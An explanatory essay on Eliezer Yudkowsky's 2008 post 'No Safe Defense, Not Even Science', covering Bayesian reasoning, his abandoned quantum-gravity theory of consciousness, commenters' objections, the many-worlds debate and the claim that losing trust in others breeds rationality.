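# "No Safe Defense, Not Even Science": Yudkowsky on why no method guarantees against error

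## The mistake behind the post

*No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008) is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher. He argues that a person can follow the scientific method faithfully and still turn out to have been a fool. He says no other known procedure rules this out, including the probabilistic reasoning he recommends. His main evidence is his own mistaken theory of consciousness, which he held at about eighteen and thought stupid by twenty-three.

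Yudkowsky published the post on 18 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, as part of a long series on quantum physics that he had begun on 9 April. *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, his index to the series, lists it seventh in the last part, "Rationality and Science". There he asks why physicists had not all accepted the many-worlds interpretation if the case for it was as clear as he believed. On that interpretation, every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. He included the post in his 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. LessWrong, the discussion site that took over his posts, has since put the book's contents online, where the post is also seventh in its sequence, *Science and Rationality* (2017).

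### Science, Traditional Rationality and Bayesian reasoning

Yudkowsky capitalises "Science" to mean an ideal that scientists learn, that experiment decides which hypothesis wins, as distinct from how scientists and universities behave. He recalls that at eighteen he readily admitted that academia was slow, misallocated resources and mistreated its heretics. This did not weaken his belief in the ideal, because people's failure to live up to an ideal is no reason to doubt it. In the comments, Tim Tyler asked what the capital letter meant, and Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, identified the view as essentially that of Karl Popper, who held that observation can refute a theory but never prove it. Turney added that later philosophers had criticised and revised Popper extensively. If he is right, Yudkowsky's target is narrower than the word "Science" suggests, and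 an objection to Popper's rule does not necessarily apply to every account of scientific method.

Traditional Rationality is Yudkowsky's name for the advice on clear thinking that a bookish teenager could pick up from popular writing. LessWrong's reference page *traditional rationality* lists typical sources: Richard Feynman's memoirs, Thomas Kuhn on scientific revolutions, Martin Gardner on bad science, and Karl Popper on falsifiability. A reader of these books learns to make predictions that could fail and to drop an idea once definite evidence refutes it. The page calls this a very large improvement over nothing, but objects that it lets you go on believing an idea if you want to until it is refuted.

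Bayesian reasoning removes that permission. A Bayesian holds each belief with a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as observations come in. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering a particular piece of evidence. *Evidence* is any observation that would be more likely if one hypothesis were true than if a rival were, and the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely it would be. The Alignment Forum's *raz glossary*, a community guide to the book, gives the example of a murder by knife. If Professor Plum were the killer, there would be a 25% chance that he used a knife. If Mrs White were the killer, the chance would be 5%, so the ratio is 25/5, or 5, in favor of Plum's guilt.

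It does not follow that Plum is probably guilty, since that depends on the prior too. The rule for combining the two, a form of Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A Yudkowsky essay on Read the Sequences, a website that reproduces the book, applies Bayes' theorem to breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women who come for routine screening have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it. The odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so a positive result raises the odds to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who accepts the three starting percentages cannot reject the answer by saying the test was not definite enough. He thinks science requires much less, only that people accept reality once the evidence is overwhelming.

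This method is not unique to Yudkowsky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes using conditional probabilities to measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis as the approach that epistemologists and logicians have studied most widely in recent years. The method is easier to apply to the screening example, which supplies the prior, than to a theory of consciousness, which comes without one.

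### The theory

By his own account, the young Yudkowsky trusted books more than people. He lost confidence early in the sanity of his family and teachers, but he felt, without ever putting it into words, that he would be safe if he did what Feynman told him to do.

At about eighteen, Yudkowsky came up with an explanation of consciousness. In *When Science Can't Help*, on Read the Sequences, he summarizes it in one sentence, saying that closed timelike curves hiding in quantum gravity cause consciousness. A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that loops back to its starting point, so anything travelling along it would arrive in its own past. Quantum gravity is the unfinished theory that would join quantum mechanics to gravity. Yudkowsky adds that this is not the whole story, "not even close". In *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, on the same site, he declines to describe the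 theory because the tale would be long and complicated. Because he has never laid the idea out in full, outsiders have only his recollection from about ten years later and cannot check his verdict on it.

Yudkowsky's theory could be tested by looking for quantum coherence in neurons, a condition in which the alternative states of a system stay in step and can still interfere with one another. He expected it to turn up in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. The physicist Roger Penrose had already proposed that neurons exploit quantum gravity, and Yudkowsky expected future neurologists to find that they do. He said he wanted to test the idea, and believed that saying so was all he was obliged to do.

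The prediction is still open. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports test-tube signs of quantum-optical effects in microtubules but calls their relevance to the intact brain uncertain. Echternach, who is sympathetic to the idea, notes in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) that nobody has yet measured how long coherence lasts in an intact microtubule. Calculations have not settled this either, as the estimates compared in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) range from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹ of a second.

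By twenty-three, Yudkowsky had concluded that the theory was stupid, without waiting for the measurement. He mentions no experiment that changed his mind. When he looked back at how he had come to believe the theory, he found that he had carefully obeyed the rules he knew.

### Where the rules let him down

The prediction he was proud of was not evidence for his theory, because nobody had tested it yet. It showed that the theory could fail, as Popper's rule requires, but not how probable the theory was at that point. Anyone can draw equally testable predictions from any number of theories, nearly all of them false.

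At the time, only observations that people had already made could have raised the theory's probability, and the theory explained none of them. In Yudkowsky's terms, it made no *retrospective* predictions, meaning that nothing then known about brains or experience was more likely if the theory was true than if it was false. He had learned from a tradition that did not count such predictions in a theory's favor. There was a decent reason for this, since a theorist who already knows the answer can adjust a theory to fit it, but a Bayesian has to include known facts when judging how probable a theory is.

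Yudkowsky then compares his theory with "I don't know". Someone who says "I don't know" spreads probability thinly over many possible observations. A definite theory gains support over that answer by concentrating probability on the observations people go on to make, which gives it a likelihood ratio above one. His theory had no such advantage. If the known facts were about as likely with it as without it, the ratio was about one, and the facts left the odds almost unchanged. He therefore asks what reason he had, at the time, to believe anything more complicated than "I don't know".

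So the theory's plausibility depended entirely on its prior probability, which should have been low for a theory this elaborate. Yudkowsky says he knew about Occam's razor, the maxim that favours simpler explanations, but not about the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging several claims together more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this error famous. Even the one-sentence version of his theory, with its microtubule prediction, combines five claims: that ordinary brain activity cannot account for consciousness, that quantum gravity can, that quantum gravity permits closed timelike curves, that neurons use them, and that coherence survives in microtubules. If each claim has even odds, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all five are true is 1 in 32, or about 3%. These numbers are only an illustration (Yudkowsky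 offers none), and even odds seem generous for most of the claims.

A defender of the older advice could fairly reply that it included Occam's razor, which already counts against a theory like this one, so perhaps the young Yudkowsky broke a rule without noticing. He would answer that the version he had was too vague to stop him. He had read complicated thoughts in science books and supposed that he could think in the same style, but he had not understood that a long argument comes out right only when overwhelming evidence pins down every step. I think the reply still has some force, because the older advice may have been too vague rather than misleading.

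He could also have noticed, without any arithmetic, that consciousness seemed exactly as mysterious to him after he invented his answer as it had before. He had taken care to avoid what the books forbade, such as magic, mysticism and carbon chauvinism (the view that only carbon-based life can have a mind), and he told himself that his theory was just physics like the rest of physics. But he had no steps leading from the physics to the experience, so calling the cause "quantum gravity" explained no more than calling it magic would have. Ma and Wang find a similar gap in the published quantum theories, none of which yet explains how the proposed processes give rise to experience. The gap also weakens the microtubule prediction, because coherence could exist in microtubules and have nothing to do with consciousness. Even a positive result would therefore have supported his theory less than he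 thought.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is about lost time. In *When Science Can't Help* he imagines spending ten years testing the theory, and in *My Wild and Reckless Youth* he imagines spending thirty. If he stayed honest about what the theory predicted and accepted the disproof when it came, he would have followed the rules. Other scientists would have had one fewer hypothesis to consider, but he would have lost a large part of his working life. The rule "go and test it" applies to every theory, wherever it came from, so it doesn't help a scientist choose which one is worth ten years of work. Yudkowsky calls this both the great strength of Science and its great weakness.

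A commenter called "bambi" objected that scientists forgive negative results but rarely reward them, unless many people believed the refuted theory. This seems true of working science, and a supervisor or funder would probably have steered an eighteen-year-old towards something else. Yudkowsky grants much of this in *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, where he says that science relies on people who can pick out promising hypotheses before there is proof. His complaint holds against the ideal of science in books, which was what he had to go on. The lost decades are also hypothetical, since he believed the theory at eighteen and had given it up by twenty-three.

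Yudkowsky also credits Traditional Rationality with helping him recover from his mistake. Without it, he writes, he would have been "completely screwed". He does not explain how it helped, but tying an idea to physics and to a possible observation at least makes it possible to find out that the idea is wrong. He complains that the advice kept him from the mistakes it named but not from others. He does not promise that Bayesian reasoning would have saved him either. He calls it an imprecise art as he practises it, supported by some mathematics and experimental psychology, and says only that "maybe that will be enough".

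## Yudkowsky's argument that no method makes reasoning safe

One teenager's mistake does not show that every method can fail the person who uses it. For that, Yudkowsky needs an argument about what methods require of people. In plain words it goes like this:

1. To be a good scientist by the ideal he learned, a person only has to think of an experiment that could test an idea, run it and accept the result.
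2. A person can do all of this and still believe something foolish for years, because the ideal leaves people free to believe what they like until the result comes in.
3. Bayesian reasoning is stricter, since it fixes how strongly to believe an idea before the experiment as well as after it. But people cannot carry it out exactly on most real questions, so they can never be sure they are doing it right.
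4. So there is no known set of rules that a person can obey and thereby know that they reasoned well.
5. So responsibility for a belief stays with the person who holds it.

Yudkowsky's complaint is that the rules he was following allowed him to reason badly. He thinks he could have seen at eighteen that his quantum-gravity theory had nothing in its favor, but the rules did not require him to check. His claim is stronger than the claim that science can err, which everyone grants. A well-run experiment can mislead by chance, and a theory can pass many tests before it fails one, without anyone having reasoned badly. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient a 7.5% chance of cancer, and later learns that she has it, may have judged the evidence perfectly.

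The fourth step covers every known method, although the first three examine only two. Yudkowsky partly fills this gap by remarking that "Ideas should be tested by experiment" is so loose that almost anyone can believe they are obeying it, while probability theory is so exact that people who try to use it can see themselves falling short. This suggests that a rule strict enough to prevent foolishness is probably too hard to follow with confidence. Yudkowsky does not prove that every rule must have this problem, and his conclusion is limited to "known" methods. Formal mathematics comes closest to avoiding it, because a computer can check every step of a proof, but the check cannot show whether the proof's assumptions are true of the world.

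### An exact rule with an uncertain starting point

In the breast cancer example, 1% of the women had cancer, and a woman who tested positive had about a 7.5% chance of having it. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that even 7.4% or 7.6% would be the wrong estimate given the same figures.

If 5% of the women have cancer instead, then out of 10,000 women, the same test detects 400 of the 500 cancers and gives false positives for 950 of the other 9,500 women. A woman who tests positive now has a 400 in 1,350 chance of having cancer, or about 30%. The test is the same and the arithmetic is right both times, but the second answer is about four times the first. A doctor who doesn't know which rate applies to a patient can follow the rule perfectly and still get the probability badly wrong.

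More evidence would shrink the difference. After three positive results, the two starting rates lead to probabilities of about 84% and 96%, if the tests err independently. The prior matters most when evidence is scarce, which is when Yudkowsky wants people to reason this way instead of waiting for a decisive experiment.

There is no base rate to look up for a theory of consciousness. Yudkowsky argues that when a prior is missing, people still have to estimate it as carefully as they can, rather than choose whichever one they like. He believes a correct answer exists even when nobody can compute it.

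Some Bayesians, usually called subjective Bayesians, disagree and hold that two people can start from different priors without either making a mistake. Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives an example of how much the starting point can matter. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and wants to know the chance that the next one is red. If the maker of the urn gave every draw the same chance of being red, and picked that chance at random between 0 and 1, the answer is 4/11. If the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven red and four white are left, so the answer is 7/11. If the subjective Bayesians are right, even a flawless calculation might not single out one answer, which supports Yudkowsky's third step. But Yudkowsky would also find it harder to call his younger self a fool, since the eighteen-year-old could reply that he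 had started from an unusual prior.

### One error in a hundred steps

Yudkowsky also warns about long arguments. In science, he says, a later experiment can correct a mistake, and at worst the scientist loses a couple of decades. People who reason ahead of the evidence lack that check, so a single error in a hundred steps can lead them to any conclusion.

If each step in an argument has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% per step, it is under 1%. These figures assume the worst case, in which the conclusion depends on every step. An argument with several independent lines of support can still hold if one of them contains a bad step. Yudkowsky points out in another essay on Read the Sequences that errors also do less damage in school lessons, because a pupil who misses one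 point will go on to hear fifty others that happen to be correct.

Yudkowsky does not think that learning the mathematics is enough to prevent such errors. In another essay on Read the Sequences, his example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved that Bayesians with the same priors cannot agree to disagree, and who is a believing Orthodox Jew. This example will persuade only readers who already think the evidence counts against religion. Yudkowsky gives a better reason in the post itself, which is that people cannot observe what their own minds are doing. Someone who tries to correct for a bias they have learned about cannot reliably tell whether they have corrected too little or too much. Writing in 2008, he added that his kind of Bayesian practice had no textbooks or experienced teachers to help with this.

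### Saying "I could be wrong" and expecting to be

At eighteen, Yudkowsky would have agreed with most of this. He said "I could be wrong, but…" when he was supposed to, and he accepted that people may question even the scientific method. But he did not believe that he could follow the method in real life and still fail badly. He thought he should look for flaws but did not expect to find any.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, proper scientific humility involves admitting that you might be wrong and taking specific actions to prepare for it. For example, the young Yudkowsky could have asked a hostile neurologist to attack his theory, or decided in advance how many years he was willing to spend on it.

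This advice makes sense if the expectation of error is about many beliefs at once, though a person who expects a particular belief to be false ought to give it up. Someone who holds a hundred independent beliefs, and is right to be 99% sure of each, should expect about one of them to be false. The chance that at least one is false is about 63%. They have no reason to drop any particular belief, but good reason to keep checking. Yudkowsky describes the hard part as living with the knowledge that there are serious flaws you have not found.

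### The flaw in the postscript

In a postscript, Yudkowsky says that while reviewing a draft he noticed a "fairly inexcusable flaw in reasoning" that affects one of his conclusions. He says he left it in, in case anyone thought that taking his advice had made them safe. He also warns that readers who seize on a false flaw to reassure themselves of how critical they are will end up worse off than before.

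In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, readers have suggested possible flaws in its reasoning. Roland at first found none, then suggested that the warning defeats itself because people feel safer once warned. KvmanThinking thought that people notice the disillusionments Yudkowsky describes because they are rational, rather than wanting to be rational because of the disillusionments. Another reader, dranorter, pointed out that the post first traces the change to childhood and family, but later to a break with Science. Emiya thought that Yudkowsky gave too much weight to the danger of following well-tested but imperfect rules, and too little to the danger of trying to outsmart them.

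Emiya's suggestion matters most because it would change what a reader ought to do. If no method is safe, departing from the usual method isn't safe either, and someone who wants to break a rule for bad reasons can use the rule's imperfection as an excuse. The fourth step doesn't help a reader decide which risk to take.

The post may contain no planted flaw. One commenter was reminded of a teacher who put errors into his lectures, and Yudkowsky replied that this was Kai Chang's story *My Favorite Liar*, which his postscript links to. In the story, an economics professor promises his students one lie in every lecture. The most difficult lecture of the term contains none, and the students spend a weekend searching their notes before he tells them that the promise was the lie. Yudkowsky's reply does not identify a flaw in the post, and no later statement from him naming one is easy to find. MarkusRamikin,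 who counted the post among their favorites, thought that the postscript did not work. The postscript leaves readers unable to tell whether they have missed something, which seems to be its purpose, but this is not evidence for the argument.

### Turney's objections

In the comments on the post, Peter Turney, who identified Yudkowsky's "Science" with Popper's account, agreed with his general view but had two complaints. One was about Popper's central rule, that an observation can refute a theory. An observation is itself a small theory about what happened, so if theories can never be proved, how does anyone know the observation is true? Suppose a laboratory looked for quantum coherence in microtubules, as the young Yudkowsky wanted, and found none. A defender of his theory could blame the instrument, and Popper's rule alone would not show who was right.

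This changes Yudkowsky's first step more than his fourth. If Turney is right, even the supposedly easy rule is hard to follow with confidence. A later account of science could escape the conclusion only by supplying the missing guarantee, and Turney did not think any had. He had studied philosophy hoping to find the kind of rational foundation Descartes promised, and concluded that there isn't one.

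His other complaint was that "You cannot trust any rule" is itself a rule, and so applies to itself. It does undermine itself if it means an absolute ban on trust. But Yudkowsky's actual claim, that no known procedure gives a guarantee, can apply to itself without contradiction, because he can think it very probable and still admit that he might be wrong. Vladimir Nesov made a similar point in the comments, that people need not be certain of anything, including their estimates of how uncertain they are. When Nesov first appealed to probabilities, Roland had objected that people still need priors to start from, which is true and raises the problem of the urn again.

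Yudkowsky's fullest answer is in the essay with the urn on Read the Sequences. He says that people can only examine their minds with the minds they have. Even someone who decided to trust a computer program instead would be relying on their own judgment in doing so. He objects to accepting an assumption and then refusing to examine it. He would keep examining every assumption, including the ones his own thinking depends on.

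Yudkowsky does not think this permits every circular argument. He imagines a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nobody can explain how the ink would have come to match the facts about helium. For human brains there is at least a rough explanation, since natural selection would have removed creatures that could not learn from experience. He also imagines beings who expect that whatever has happened often will stop happening. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails them, they answer that it has never worked before. Their reasoning is consistent but useless, so consistency is no guarantee against error either. Yudkowsky offers no precise test for telling good loops from bad ones. He relies on common sense, and admits that a person determined to argue in a circle will call this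 reflection.

Turney's own advice was to doubt everything, but one thing at a time. He compared building a picture of the world to patching a hole in a sinking ship, with no chance to start from scratch. In a similar and famous image, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea, unable ever to put into dry dock. They can replace any plank, as long as they stand on other planks while they do it. Yudkowsky's advice to examine your mind with your present mind is much like this. If "trust nothing" means doubting everything at once, the comparison suggests it is bad advice, since the sailors would have nowhere to stand.

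Popper reached a similar conclusion. According to *Pancritical rationalism*, an online summary of a dispute among his followers, he held that no assumption is exempt from criticism and treated other people as helpers in the search for truth. But the philosopher Agassi (2012) recounts in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* that Popper also admitted that rationalism rests on a kind of faith in reason. Popper's student William Bartley objected and called him a fideist, someone who rests belief on faith. Yudkowsky is closer to Bartley in wanting no exceptions, but he says that everything needs justification, while Bartley wanted to criticize beliefs without demanding that anyone justify them first. So the fourth step is not new, and Popper would probably have accepted most of it. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky would be over whether a theory can be probable or improbable before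 anyone tests it.

### Whether people already knew this

Two commenters under the post argued that the young Yudkowsky had simply missed Popper's lesson that anyone can be wrong. Brian Jaress remembered learning in high school that the last step of the scientific method was to go back to the beginning and repeat. His lessons were full of theories replacing other theories, which strongly implied that a person can do science properly and still get the wrong answer. He added that if someone tells you the truth and you don't believe it, you cannot fairly say that they misled you. Caledonian, who was harsher, thought that Yudkowsky had trusted science too little, because he had ignored its demand for skepticism and turned the method into a religion. He found it hard to sympathize with Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had warned him against accepting the rule "do not take things on faith" on faith.

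There is a good case that the scientific method was not to blame for Yudkowsky's mistake. He says he trusted the books as a child trusts a parent, which the method does not require. His experience also doesn't show how often other people make the same mistake.

But Jaress's lesson only covers the weaker claim. It teaches pupils that theories get replaced, and so that good work can lead to a false conclusion, but not that they could choose a hypothesis badly, test it honestly for ten years and break no rule. A later commenter, neuromancer92, said that science has no step at which people ask whether an idea was reasonable to begin with, and gave the examples of spontaneous generation and the belief that spirits cause disease. Hul-Gil replied that he doubted that anyone had systematically tested most such beliefs. That is a fair reply, so the second step rests mainly on Yudkowsky's own case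 and on the wording of the ideal.

If, as Caledonian objects, anyone who ends up a fool must have failed to apply the method properly, then the method never fails, but nobody can be sure that they are applying it properly. The eighteen-year-old, for example, thought he was being skeptical. Caledonian also wrote that nothing anyone adds to the lesson will make people apply it properly, which is very close to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

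### Why some methods are still better than others

Some methods are still more reliable than others, even though none guarantees against error. Yudkowsky calls overlooking this the fallacy of gray, in which a person concludes that everything is the same shade because nothing is perfectly black or white. *The second book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of part of his book, gives the example of science and witch doctoring, which are both imperfect, though science is more reliable. In the hundred-step argument, if a more careful reasoner gets each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the chance of a flawless argument rises from 37% to about 90%.

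LessWrong's reference page *no safe defense* tells readers to apply the full force of their skepticism to everything, but also to trust authorities exactly as much as the evidence warrants. For some authorities on some questions, that will be a great deal. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues against Yudkowsky that a Bayesian who looks at the evidence could in principle find that their parents are sane and their institutions competent, and relax. Checking everything also takes time and effort, and the possibility of error alone does not show that the effort is worthwhile.

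This limits what the fifth step can mean. Reasoners remain responsible in the sense that they choose whom to trust and can choose badly. It does not follow that they should work everything out for themselves, since, as Carlsmith says, every parent is fallible, but the child may be more so.

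## The case for shared rules over private judgment

The main reason to keep to shared rules is that people reason badly alone. Yudkowsky has made this case about as well as any of his critics. On 14 May 2008, four days before the post, he published *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, which compares the ideal of Science with libertarianism. He says supporters of both distrust reasonable-sounding arguments and try to build a system more trustworthy than the people in it.

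The rules allow scientists to be stubborn and partial to their own theories, but to win the argument they must predict something new, run an experiment that could disprove the theory, and have other people get the same result. Scientists also have a reason to be honest, because great claims need replication and false ones will embarrass them. Yudkowsky admits that this works less well when scientists can get ahead through academic politics or statistical tricks, or when nobody tries to replicate results. But he thinks it fails gradually, as libertarianism does, and that a system that trusted people's reasoning would fail much worse.

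In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of this essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, one reader thought it still gave the social side too little weight. A scientist has to convince skeptical experts, who have different priors because they know different things. Retraining a whole field also takes a lot of effort, so a community has good reason to change its mind more slowly than its members do.

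Another reader pointed out that people look harder for arguments they benefit from finding. Suppose there are four arguments for a theory, each of which should double its odds, and four against, each of which should halve them. Together, all eight leave the odds unchanged. Someone who hears only the four in favor will multiply the odds by 16 without making any arithmetic mistake. A very careful Bayesian would allow for the missing arguments, but would have to guess what they were.

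Topher Hallquist, a blogger who had written a book against Christian apologetics, raised this as an objection to Yudkowsky. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes it at length in his reply, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015). Hallquist grants that an ideal reasoner might not need the rules of science, but he says that throwing them out for that reason is like abolishing the police because Superman, if he were real, could do their job. He argues that most people are safe because they live in a peaceful society, and very few because they can fight, and that social rules may likewise be the only way ordinary people can make progress on really hard questions. Hallquist also finds it strange to complain that scientists take thirty years to solve a problem, since the person complaining either has a faster method or doesn't.

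An obvious question for anyone with a faster method is what it has achieved. In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander reported that many rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, felt they had made the least progress on the art of rationality itself. He still admired Yudkowsky's work on how to change your mind.

In a more specific case, Yudkowsky accused nutrition scientists of ignoring their own evidence, citing the journalist Gary Taubes. Alexander judged half of Taubes's claims wrong, a quarter right but already well known, and a quarter right and little known. He added that Yudkowsky once sent him a diet book to check and listened when told it was wrong. Yudkowsky's record on diet is mixed, and he did best when he asked someone who knew more.

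### Private and social standards

Yudkowsky's best answer to this argument came from a commenter, Nick Tarleton, whom he quotes on Read the Sequences. Tarleton said the problem was encouraging people to adopt a private standard as lax as the social one. A community can let its members test whatever they like and wait for experimental results before accepting anything, but the members can be stricter with themselves. For example, Yudkowsky was entitled to test his theory of consciousness at eighteen, but he should not have thought it probable.

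In *No One Can Exempt You From Rationality's Laws*, Yudkowsky suggests why people confuse the two. Traditional Rationality resembles social customs, in which a theory has to earn acceptance by risking refutation. This makes it easy to pass on, since people are better at noticing cheats than errors of logic. But someone whose theory has taken that risk can easily feel entitled to believe it.

Tarleton's distinction greatly weakens the Superman comparison. A person with a stricter private standard is more like someone who pays for the police and also locks the door. Yudkowsky says in *The Dilemma* that he does not want scientists to forget about experiments once they have learned some probability theory. His example is again Robert Aumann, who helped with a project looking for hidden prophecies in the Torah and concluded that it had failed to confirm them. Aumann's mathematics had not stopped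 him from taking the idea seriously, but he got a clear answer from the test.

However, under Bayesian reasoning, people should sometimes believe less than Science permits, as with the theory of consciousness, and sometimes more than any experiment has established, as with many-worlds. Tarleton's point easily resolves the first case. A scientist who privately drops an untested idea may miss a discovery, but other people can still pursue it. Hallquist worries about the second case, where someone is confident of a conclusion that has not been through the usual checks.

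Alexander replies that people often have to reach conclusions before the checks are finished. His patients ask him whether a drug will raise their risk of dementia, or whether therapy works better than medication. He has asked two mentors, both among the top psychiatrists in his state, and they gave opposite answers, each assuring him that the research obviously supported theirs. He cannot tell a patient to wait fifty years for better studies. A former member's farewell post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, recommends testing instead of drawing a conclusion when a probability is too uncertain. That suits a researcher, but a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe before the patient leaves the office. Still, the experts in Alexander's example disagree, so it gives a doctor no reason to overrule them when they agree.

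His other example is a careful meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found evidence of psychic powers with p < 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If there were no psychic powers and nothing wrong with the studies, results that strong would turn up less than once in eight billion tries. But something may well be wrong with the studies. To use invented figures, suppose the odds of psychic powers start at one to a million, and there is a 1% chance that bad methods and unpublished failures would produce such a result anyway. Even if real psychic powers would be certain to produce it, the likelihood ratio is only 100, and the odds rise to one to 10,000. A tiny p-value therefore need not persuade anyone. Alexander sees the danger that people will use the same reasoning to dismiss a surprising truth, so he wants to make it more exact.

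The meta-analysis is a good argument against judging a claim by its p-value, but a weaker one for private judgment, because most scientists don't believe in psychic powers either. They already use priors, even if textbooks describe a different ideal, so Hallquist could accept the example without changing his position.

### Many-worlds as a test case

Yudkowsky does set his own judgment against the usual rules on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics describes a system by its wavefunction, which changes smoothly according to an equation. On the older Copenhagen interpretation, the wavefunction collapses to one definite result when somebody measures the system. Many-worlds comes from Hugh Everett's 1957 proposal to drop the collapse and apply the equation to everything, including the measuring instrument and the person reading it.

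Many-worlds makes no new prediction that anyone can practically test, so by the ideal of Science it has not earned acceptance. Yudkowsky replies in *The Dilemma* that collapse is an extra rule the evidence does not require. He says you could write the two theories as computer programs and count the lines. He is thinking of Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian reasoning in which each extra bit of program halves a theory's prior probability. If collapse took 20 extra bits (an invented number), the odds against it would be about a million to one. Both theories predict the same observations, so experiments would not change those odds.

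In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010) favored neither of the two interpretations, but he thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood Bayesianism, science, or both. He suspected that a Bayesian could not settle the dispute, because the data do not move the priors. Yudkowsky correctly agrees that the data do not move them, but he claims that the priors start far apart. One of Pigliucci's commenters offered to invent five rivals to any scientific theory, all fitting the same data, and scientists must have some reason to ignore such rivals.

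Pigliucci's better objection is that simplicity is hard to justify as a guide to truth and has often favored the wrong theory. Simplicity is also hard to measure. As a reader pointed out in the 2012 discussion, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so two careful people can get different priors. If two theories differ by only 20 bits, the choice of language could easily reverse their order.

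The shorter program also has to make the same predictions. Physicists calculate the probability of each result with the Born rule, which is part of the collapse in the Copenhagen version. Another of Pigliucci's commenters thought many-worlds would be clearly better if its supporters could derive this rule from the rest of the theory, but had not seen a convincing derivation. Without one, supporters would have to add the rule, which makes the program longer, or do without the predictions. The same commenter mentioned two other rivals, Bohm's theory of hidden variables and a theory of spontaneous collapse, neither of which needs a special rule for measurement. If the commenter is right, the dispute depends on unfinished physics, and Yudkowsky was wrong to think it a simple choice between Science and Bayes.

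Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. In a survey of more than 1,100 researchers that *Nature* published in 2025, 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation and 15% preferred many-worlds. Some supporters of many-worlds are as sure of it as Yudkowsky is. Alexander quotes the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who compares his colleagues' reluctance to accept it to Galileo refusing to believe that the Earth goes round the sun.

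The survey does not show that Yudkowsky is wrong, since he expects physicists to resist many-worlds as long as they follow the rules of Science. But he can't count many-worlds as a success for his method either, because a track record has to come from questions that somebody eventually answers. He chose the example because nobody disputes the evidence, and nobody disputes it because the two theories agree about everything people have observed. For the same reason, no result is likely to show whether he judged well.

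Even in this example, Yudkowsky was using other people to check his reasoning. He told readers to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. He also said he was relying mostly on the fact that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Robin Hanson and several thousand readers had not told him his physics was wrong.

### Whether losing trust makes people more rational

The post also claims that people do not start to grow as rationalists until they lose their basic emotional trust in the sanity of those around them. This psychological claim doesn't follow from the argument about methods. Yudkowsky had noticed that the aspiring rationalists he knew often volunteered stories about a family that joined a cult or a parent who was clinically insane. His own Orthodox Jewish upbringing seemed tame by comparison, but he thinks it had the same effect.

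Yudkowsky suggests that an unusually rational person has to go one way while everyone else goes another, which may be too frightening if the world still seems sane. He has seen people follow the arguments for many-worlds, or for freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and then stall because nobody around them believed it. He says he doesn't know how common this is, and says only that he is "not sure" people can trust and think at the same time. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2012) leaves out the doubt and says they can't.

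Some of Yudkowsky's readers were counterexamples. In the comments on his post, kilobug described having sane parents who taught mathematics, and said that learning not to trust them blindly had not required such a massive break. Vladimir Nesov became serious about rationality by puzzling over how an artificial mind could represent anything.

Hanson made a more general objection there. He thought that this kind of shock produces a "high variance response", in which some people become more rational and others fall deeper into delusion. The most rational people would then tend to have been through it, but so would the most irrational. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 lose their trust in those around them, with these results:

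| | Lost trust | Kept trust |
|---|---|---|
| Became unusually rational | 20 | 9 |
| Became unusually deluded | 30 | 9 |
| Stayed about average | 50 | 882 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

A person who loses that trust has a 20% chance of becoming unusually rational and a 30% chance of becoming unusually deluded. But someone who mostly meets unusually rational people will find that 20 of the 29, or 69%, lost their trust first, so losing it will look like the way to become rational. Yudkowsky was in that position, and he heard only the stories that people volunteered, which people with ordinary childhoods seldom do. To find out whether losing trust helps, he would have needed to follow everyone who lost it.

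There have since been some cases of delusion among rationalists. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups that came out of the rationalist community and held very strange beliefs. One, the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths. In another, Leverage Research, some researchers came to believe in demons. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups, and most of them thought the beliefs themselves were the main cause of the damage.

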